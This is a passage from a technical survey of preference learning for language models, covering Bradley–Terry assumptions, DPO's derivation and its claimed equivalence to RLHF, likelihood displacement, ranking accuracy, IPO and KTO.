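Cycles can arise even if every labeler is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and pooling their choices gives the two-thirds cycle above.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a subtler problem, in which each user follows a Bradley–Terry model but users have different utilities. RLHF pools their choices and fits one set of rewards, as if a single "mythical" user had made them all. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(5(u-u'))$. A fifth of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give A a utility of 0 and every other response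 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses it 38 percent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with one another. RLHF therefore gives all the responses nearly the same reward, even though the average utility of A is 0.2 and that of every other response is 0.08.

These pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model almost perfectly, with equal rewards for everything. The triangle-curl is close to zero, so checking for violations would reveal nothing, even though one response is two and a half times as good on average. Information about how strongly the minority cares is lost because $\sigma$ flattens out, since a user can't choose A more than 100 percent of the time.

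Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. They prove that when choices are as sharp as in this example and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. RLHF without a KL constraint guarantees a distortion of at most 6.4. With the constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially as choices get sharper. This happens when most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted reward is then accurate for that response but may reverse the order of two others, and the constraint leaves the policy choosing between those two. Nash learning from human feedback, which drops rewards and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, achieves the optimal guarantee. These are all worst-case results,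 and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

### How far real preferences depart from the model

Wills and colleagues did not measure triangle-curl on real preferences, and they leave designing an estimator to future work. Measuring it is difficult with the usual datasets because estimating the sum around one triangle requires several votes on each of its three pairs, and most datasets have only one vote on one pair per prompt. Rankings like those behind InstructGPT do cover whole triangles, but a ranking by one person is transitive by construction.

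The available evidence is therefore indirect. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples of chatbots in which the first beat the second in most votes and the second beat the third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77 percent of triples from Chatbot Arena and 57 percent in a controlled dataset. Some of the failures may come from pairs with few votes, and the rankings are of chatbots rather than single responses. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) used records of competitive games to fit a model that permits cycles. The model correctly predicted 76.6 percent of StarCraft II matches, against 71.3 percent for Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry was slightly ahead on professional tennis, 65.8 percent to 65.2. How badly the assumption fails seems to depend on what is being compared.

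Language models, which now supply many of the labels for preference training, also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more intransitivity than sampling noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and dataset it tested. In a set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

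Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to anticipate, from how a dataset was made, when the Bradley–Terry model might not hold. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" source, the model holds automatically. The reward is then the log of the ratio of the good source's probability of producing the response to the bad source's. Some datasets contain chosen responses made by editing the rejected ones, so the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign.

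### Why the fitted rewards are still useful

In the 70 percent example, the fitted model ordered every pair correctly even though all its probabilities were wrong. The order was right because, when the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool, the fitted rewards rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, as Gölz and colleagues point out. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The reward is therefore easy to interpret, but it depends on which responses were compared, so a mediocre response scores well if labelers mostly saw it beside bad ones.

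The logistic loss has a justification of its own that does not need the model. Consider a predictor $f$ that looks at both responses together and isn't restricted to differences between rewards. The $f$ with the lowest logistic loss equals the true log-odds, which are positive exactly when labelers usually prefer the first response. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result, called a calibration inequality, to predictors that come close to this optimum:

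$$P^*-P(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the share of preferences that $f$ predicts correctly, $P^*$ is the highest share possible, and $\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*$ is the excess loss. A predictor with a small excess loss must get most preferences right.

The guarantee is loose. In the 70 percent example, it allows a shortfall of up to 13 percentage points, although the actual shortfall is zero. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 5 points requires an excess loss below 0.00125. Since $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the best loss of an unrestricted predictor, a model built on scalar rewards can't achieve it when triangle-curl is above zero. Wills and colleagues add that predicting preferences well does not guarantee good generated text.

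Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show that if we measure the excess against the best loss that real networks can achieve, a network can have almost no excess loss and still get every comparison wrong. If every comparison involves two near-synonyms and labelers always prefer the second, all the networks give the two responses nearly the same reward and so have nearly the same loss. A network that gives them exactly the same reward comes very close to the best of these losses, but under Mohri and Zhong's rule for ties it gets every comparison wrong. They conclude that the usual losses guarantee nothing about order for such networks unless training also enforces a minimum margin between rewards. The inequality above still holds here, but it is useless because the excess loss against an unrestricted predictor is 0.69, which makes the bound larger than 1.

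Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If we generate ten responses and keep the one with the highest reward, we will keep the same one under any rewards that order them correctly. They call this order consistency and propose a simpler way to aim for it, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. In more than 12,000 training runs, they found this to be an effective alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, which suggests that the form of the choice model doesn't explain why reward models work.

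Their theorem is harder to apply. It guarantees that a model which predicts the labels well enough will also recover the true order. But for the guarantee to hold with 90 percent probability, the model must predict at least 98.5 percent of the labels correctly. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another far less often than that.

The RLHF objective also depends on more than the order of the rewards, because the size of the gaps between them affects how far the policy moves. In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta=1$, a reward gap of 1 gave the better response a probability of 73 percent. A gap of 3 would raise that to 95 percent without changing the order.

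### When preferences are certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives a prediction from this dependence on size. If labelers always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, which is also infinite. The policy should then never produce B, however large $\beta$ is, and the KL term no longer restrains it.

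They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds in the objective with the preference probability itself. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the pull away from the reference policy is limited. In practice, IPO trains the policy so that its log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one exceed the reference policy's by a fixed amount, $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO always gains by widening the margin. With two responses, a reference policy that gives each 50 percent, and a very strong penalty of $\beta=10$, the two objectives lead to these policies:

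| Labelers prefer A | Fitted reward gap | Best policy's probability of A, RLHF or DPO | Best policy's probability of A, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 52.1% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 61.3% | 51.2% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 66.6% | 51.2% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 51.2% |

Few real preferences are unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80 percent of labelers prefer A and we ask three of them, all three will choose A about half the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference looks certain. If a response loses its only comparison, lowering its reward always improves the Bradley–Terry fit, so no finite reward is best and the response's probability should approach zero.

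RLHF did not collapse like this. Azar and colleagues suggest this is because reward models are underfitted in practice. Training stops, or regularization intervenes, before the rewards grow very large. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model. If they are right, RLHF is stable partly because developers never reach the optimum that its derivation assumes. The explanation is post hoc, and it implies that fitting a reward model more closely to its data would weaken the KL term, which Azar and colleagues did not test.

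Azar and colleagues tested the prediction about DPO on toy problems. One had three possible actions and three recorded preferences: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put nearly all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The result confirms the algebra, but it was almost guaranteed, because the policy had a separate parameter for each action and training ran almost to convergence. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, and its training usually stops much earlier. The paper left experiments on language models to future work, so it shows what DPO's loss produces after long enough training, but not how close a real model comes to that result.

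## Direct preference optimization and its claimed equivalence to RLHF

DPO training on language models stops well short of the extreme in that toy problem, but it often makes the responses that labelers chose less likely, and many trained models still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Both findings seem to contradict the derivation from which Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF, but whether the contradiction is real depends on what the derivation proves.

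### The derivation

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, described earlier:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Computing the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model.

The next step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

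$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

In the earlier example with two responses, the rewards were 1 and 0, the reference gave each response a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ was 1. The optimal policy has probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and $\ln Z$ is 0.62. The formula returns $0.38+0.62=1$ for the better response and $-0.62+0.62=0$ for the worse one, which are the original rewards.

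The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same $\beta\ln Z(x)$, so this term, which is infeasible to compute, cancels. This gives a formula for how often labelers prefer one response to another, written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy.

Finally, we replace the unknown optimal policy with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$. This gives each response an implicit reward,

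$$\hat r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and we fit these rewards to the labels with the same logistic loss that trains a reward model. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO therefore fits a reward model whose scores come from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form loses no generality. Any reward function can take this form after adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

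The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The factor in front is a weight that equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, and shrinks as the policy learns to favour the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. They interpret the second factor as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one.

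### What the derivation predicts

A reader of this would probably expect training to reach the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective and to make chosen responses more likely. They would also expect the trained policy to give each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected response it was paired with.

Only the expectation that DPO reaches the RLHF optimum has a proof, and the proof depends on several conditions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with enough labels to show how often each response wins. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find the minimum of the loss.

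The other two expectations can fail even if all these conditions hold. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. The RLHF optimum gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Labelers comparing the two weaker responses usually choose the one with a reward of 1, but its probability should still fall from 0.33 to 0.11 because the third response is much better. The optimum can also rank some pairs incorrectly. It multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so a bad response can remain more probable than a better one if the reference favours it strongly enough.

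A fall in the chosen response's probability does not refute the derivation. It matters which responses gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss does not specify this.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the name likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. Several groups had already observed it. The loss allows it because only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities matters. Here are two policies that DPO with $\beta=0.1$ cannot tell apart:

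| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.847 | 0.517 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.517 |

Both policies make the chosen response 50 times as likely as the rejected one. But Policy B halves the chosen response's probability and moves the freed probability to responses that no labeler has compared.

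One cause of displacement is the usual way of making the reference policy. When no suitable reference policy is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning one on the chosen responses. If the result matched the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, the average of $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses would be minus the forward KL divergence, so it could never be positive. Any change to the policy would then make chosen responses less likely on average. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, also attribute the decline of implicit rewards during training to the choice of reference policy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage.

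Another cause is that the two terms of the gradient act on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small step of size $c$ in the direction $g_w-g_l$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by $c\,(g_w\cdot g_w-g_w\cdot g_l)$. With $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, this change is $c\,(1-2)=-c$, and the rejected response's log-probability changes by $c\,(2-5)=-3c$. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by $2c$. The chosen response's log-probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $g_w\cdot g_w$, which is more likely if the responses are similar.

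Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, put more weight on an imbalance in the loss. They differentiate it with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and find that if these are 0.1 and 0.001, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. On their account, training increasingly acts to suppress rejected responses and has less control over the chosen ones. They demonstrate the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, where the chosen responses gained probability at first but later lost it to responses that appeared in no comparison.

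The imbalance cannot produce the fall by itself. Training adjusts parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly, and the gradient above gives the two log-probabilities equal weight. If each response had its own adjustable score, as in a lookup table, training on a single pair would always make the chosen response more likely. Yan and colleagues add that chosen and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns, and this overlap explains most of the fall.

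### Which pairs cause displacement

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training on many examples or many tokens, or to the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues removed most of these causes by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are averages over ten prompts. Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front, but some went to the opposite answer.

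In their explanation, training on a pair pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the chosen and rejected tokens. For example, a single coordinate might run from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is +1, a push towards agreement. This raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of both "No" and "Never". The loss still improves because the score of "Never" falls further than that of "No".

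For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$. It has the same form as the gradient calculation above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a large fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation treats the internal vectors as freely adjustable, but in a real network they are not, so the prediction could easily have failed.

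They tested it by ranking the pairs in two public datasets by score and training on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the higher a group's score, the more displacement it showed. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Two other measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits that separate the responses and the other on only their final internal vectors, did not predict displacement.

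This is good evidence for the mechanism, though response length complicates it. Almost all inner products between vectors in these models are positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses, and length itself was not one of the two rival measures.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

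After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues had held out of training. Developers often accept some loss of safety for a more helpful model, but nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness.

In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal and, through the shared parameters, often that of the other too, which leaves more probability for compliance. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

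Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses also prevented the fall, but increased refusals less. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were of the same kind, so a developer might get much of the benefit just by discarding such pairs.

The experiment used responses generated by the models themselves, which is the usual advice for making DPO safer. In Yan and colleagues' small network, such data reduced how much probability shifted to unseen responses. In this experiment it made things worse in one respect, because when a model usually refuses, both responses in a pair will usually be refusals. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly harmless in ordinary instruction training, where DPO has a good record and the responses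 that gain probability are often as good as the chosen ones.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, four widely used models ranked only 40 to 42 percent of pairs correctly. Since longer texts have lower probabilities and labelers often choose the longer response, Chen and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities for length, which raised the figures to 53 or 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

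Two of the four models, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, were trained with RLHF and did no better at ranking than the two trained with DPO. Poor ranking is therefore not a sign that DPO has departed from RLHF.

To see how well the methods could do in principle, Chen and colleagues used the formula for the optimum. If a fraction $\alpha$ of labelers prefers the chosen response, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

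With typical values of $\beta$, the ideal policies would have ranked 93 to 99 percent of pairs correctly, or 73 to 98 percent after adjusting for length. These ceilings are probably too high, because a handful of raters can agree by chance, yet Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to just under 1 wherever all the raters agreed, which makes the last factor very large. But the gap between 42 and 99 percent is too large for this overestimate to explain.

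Training usually stops long before the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the loss on held-out data was lowest when fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked training pairs had switched to the right order. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

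A pair's ranking is very hard to reverse when the reference policy makes the rejected response much more likely than the chosen one. If the rejected response is $e^c$ times as likely under the reference policy, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below $-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.474 if $c$ is 5, to 0.127 if $c$ is 20 and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50.

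DPO can still improve what a model writes. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs rose together with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. Once the policy had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to quality, and DPO's success should not be attributed to it.

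### Whether equivalence requires a well-ranked optimum

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the derivation contains a hidden assumption. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected response it is paired with.

We can check this with one pair. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 and the reward gap 1, so that 73 percent of labelers prefer the chosen response. Suppose the reference model's log-ratio $\ln(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l))$ is −20, which makes the rejected response about 485 million times as likely as the chosen one. Log-ratios of this size are ordinary for long texts, and in Yang and colleagues' data their standard deviation was 47.

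The RLHF optimum adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$ to the reference policy's log-ratio, giving $-20+10=-10$. The rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, which violates the condition. With unlimited labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the predicted preference matches the true 73 percent. That requires $0.1\,(\delta+20)=1$, where $\delta$ is the trained policy's log-ratio, so $\delta$ is also $-10$. The average loss is 0.693 at the reference and 0.582 at this optimum. Raising $\delta$ to 0, where the two responses are equally likely, would increase the loss to 0.665.

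DPO and RLHF therefore agree exactly in a case where the theorem implies they must differ. The derivation's central substitution is sound, but the optimum need not prefer the chosen response under either method.

The error is in the half of the proof that covers violations. That half starts from the RLHF optimum and lowers the DPO loss by widening the margin, which works only if every label favours the chosen response. With the true mixture of labels, widening the margin would raise the loss because 27 percent of the labels disagree. If every label did agree, widening the margin would lower the loss for any reference policy, so the argument would also rule out equivalence in the cases where the other half of the proof establishes it. An equation in the paper's appendix gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF, with no condition on the ranking.

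In the appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, and say their assumption is about the objectives instead. The DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the policy favours the chosen response more, so its optimum lies at infinity, while the RLHF optimum is finite and may favour the rejected response. This is a fair description of most real datasets, which have one label per pair. But the problem is that a single label makes the preference look certain, which is the problem that led to IPO, and it arises whether the reference's log-ratio is −20 or +20.

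They also acknowledge that RLHF may end up preferring rejected responses, but argue that this is an explicit trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, which a developer can adjust. They say DPO's loss curve does not show when the model prefers rejected responses. This practical complaint is stronger than the theorem. In the example, the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely, so progress slows well before the ranking changes. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that few pairs switch.

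Yang and colleagues estimate that the RLHF optimum would rank 45.5 percent of pairs wrongly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The estimate depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward gap divided by $\beta$ was 0.20, which implies a gap of 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers would then choose the better response 50.5 percent of the time. Preferences that weak are implausible, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale. If the typical gap were 1 and the log-ratios roughly followed a normal distribution, the RLHF optimum would rank about 37 percent of pairs wrongly. That is still a lot of pairs, yet DPO raised this model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, from 13.5 to 25.1 percent.

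### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward doesn't correspond to any policy the network can represent, DPO finds the implicit reward that best matches the preferences in the data. Which reward that is depends on how often each pair of responses appears.

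Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO increases $\theta$ because labelers prefer A to C. This lowers the probability of B, the best response.

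With $\beta=10$, DPO settles at $\theta=0.1$. The probability of B falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.968. In the same family of policies, RLHF with the true reward would give a $\theta$ of about −0.05 and an average reward of 1.017. Its average reward can never be lower than the reference's, because staying at the reference is always an option. If the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would also move $\theta$ in the right direction, to about −0.04.

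The difference between DPO and RLHF here comes entirely from the restricted policy, since the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are infinitely many of them, and the reference policy gives every response a non-negligible probability. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that DPO finds the RLHF policy if the network can represent the true reward. Their proof assumes nothing about which response that policy prefers, which is further evidence against Yang and colleagues' condition.

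It is harder to judge how much this matters in practice. A policy with one parameter is far more restricted than a large network, which can fit a wide variety of preferences. Most of the theory also covers only small departures from the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives the implicit rewards extra freedom during training, and report that it consistently beats DPO on held-out preferences. Their account predicts this improvement, but we can't tell how much of DPO's error came from the restriction without comparing DPO with a well-optimized RLHF policy on the same network and the same true reward.

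### Other interpretations of the loss

Researchers have also derived or described the DPO loss in other ways. These accounts do not change the loss or what training does, so their value depends on whether they predict something nobody had thought to look for.

The original derivation treats a whole response as one action, but language models choose one token at a time. The standard reinforcement learning tool for such sequences is the Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward after each possible choice. *From r to Q* shows that a model's raw token scores can serve as a Q-function. When we add up the rewards along a response, the intermediate values cancel, and the one that remains depends only on the prompt. It therefore drops out when we compare two responses to the same prompt, just as $Z(x)$ did, which gives the DPO loss again.

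In this framework, every language model, even one with random weights, has the optimal Q-function for some reward, so this result predicts nothing specific to models trained with DPO. However, the paper also draws three more specific conclusions. The implicit reward of each token should help show which parts of a response are good or bad, searching for high-probability responses should work like searching for high-reward ones, and the choice of reference model should affect whether implicit rewards decline.

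The claim about individual tokens is the most distinctive. The implicit reward of a response is always a sum over its tokens, but the individual terms did not have to be meaningful. The paper reports that DPO does assign some credit to individual tokens. The evidence from search is weaker. A simple beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step, improved on ordinary DPO output, but beam search helped language systems long before DPO, so other theories would also predict the improvement.

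Yang and colleagues interpret DPO as margin ranking, a technique from search engines in which one item must outscore another by a set amount. As $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta_\theta\big)$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\delta_\theta$ are the log-ratios of the reference and the trained policy. The target margin is $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and when that is negative, a policy can meet it while still preferring the rejected response.

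But DPO training starts from the reference policy, where $\delta_\theta=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and this expression is already zero. If the expression described DPO accurately, training would leave the policy unchanged. Instead, the loss at that point is 0.693, and its gradient pushes the policy past the supposed target. The limit therefore predicts poorly when training stops.

If negative targets cause the trouble, DPO should get worse with references that have more of them, and removing them should help. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. Their own method, CPO, which adds an extra margin for each pair, reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. This supports the idea that extra margins help when the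 reference is bad, although fine-tuning on bad responses also damages a model in other ways.

Another variant replaced every negative target with zero and left the rest of DPO unchanged. With the original reference, it scored 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for CPO. Both methods deal with the negative targets, so most of that ten-point difference must come from something else in CPO.

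## Prospect theory as the rationale for KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) starts from a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, whereas DPO starts from a model of how people choose between two responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived the method to learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses, which are easier to collect than preference pairs. They report that KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and they attribute part of the success of DPO and PPO to the same psychology.

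### The value function

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people who choose between gambles often don't maximize their expected winnings. The theory gives each outcome $z$ a subjective value that depends on a reference point $z_0$, such as the amount a person already has:

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

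In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median values across participants were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. With these values, gaining \$100 has a value of 57.5 and gaining \$200 has a value of 106, which is less than twice as much. This effect, called diminishing sensitivity, applies to losses too, so the curve is S-shaped. Losing \$100 has a value of −129, which is larger in size than the 57.5 for gaining \$100, and this difference is called loss aversion.

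The theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues left that part out because users never see a language model's full distribution over responses.

### From the value function to a loss

In KTO, the outcome is not an amount of money but the log-ratio $r$, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely. The loss on one response is

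$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is labelled good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{if it is labelled bad}\end{cases}$$

KTO departs from prospect theory in several ways. It replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic curve $\sigma$. Both curves are S-shaped, but only the logistic one flattens toward a limit. Doubling a gain from \$100 to \$200 raises its value by 84 percent under the power function, whereas doubling $r-z_0$ from 50 to 100 with $\beta=0.1$ raises $\sigma$ only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

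The reference point should be the reverse KL divergence. Sampling from the policy to estimate it is slow, so the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but add that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards whatever that person had recently judged.

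Finally, both weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, are 1 by default, so the default loss has no loss aversion. Even unequal weights would not quite reproduce it, because prospect theory applies $\lambda$ to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO chooses the weight by the response's label. A good response that has become less likely counts as a loss in prospect theory, but KTO still gives it the weight for good responses.

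### Changing one part at a time

To test these choices, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass through the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They split each pair into a good and a bad response and altered parts of the loss. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains harder reasoning tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
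|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave curve ($\ln\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, identity function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

Most of KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment comes from flattening the curve for losses as well as gains. DPO's concave curve flattens only for gains, and giving KTO that curve brings all three scores close to DPO's. The estimated reference point helps less, adding 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH.

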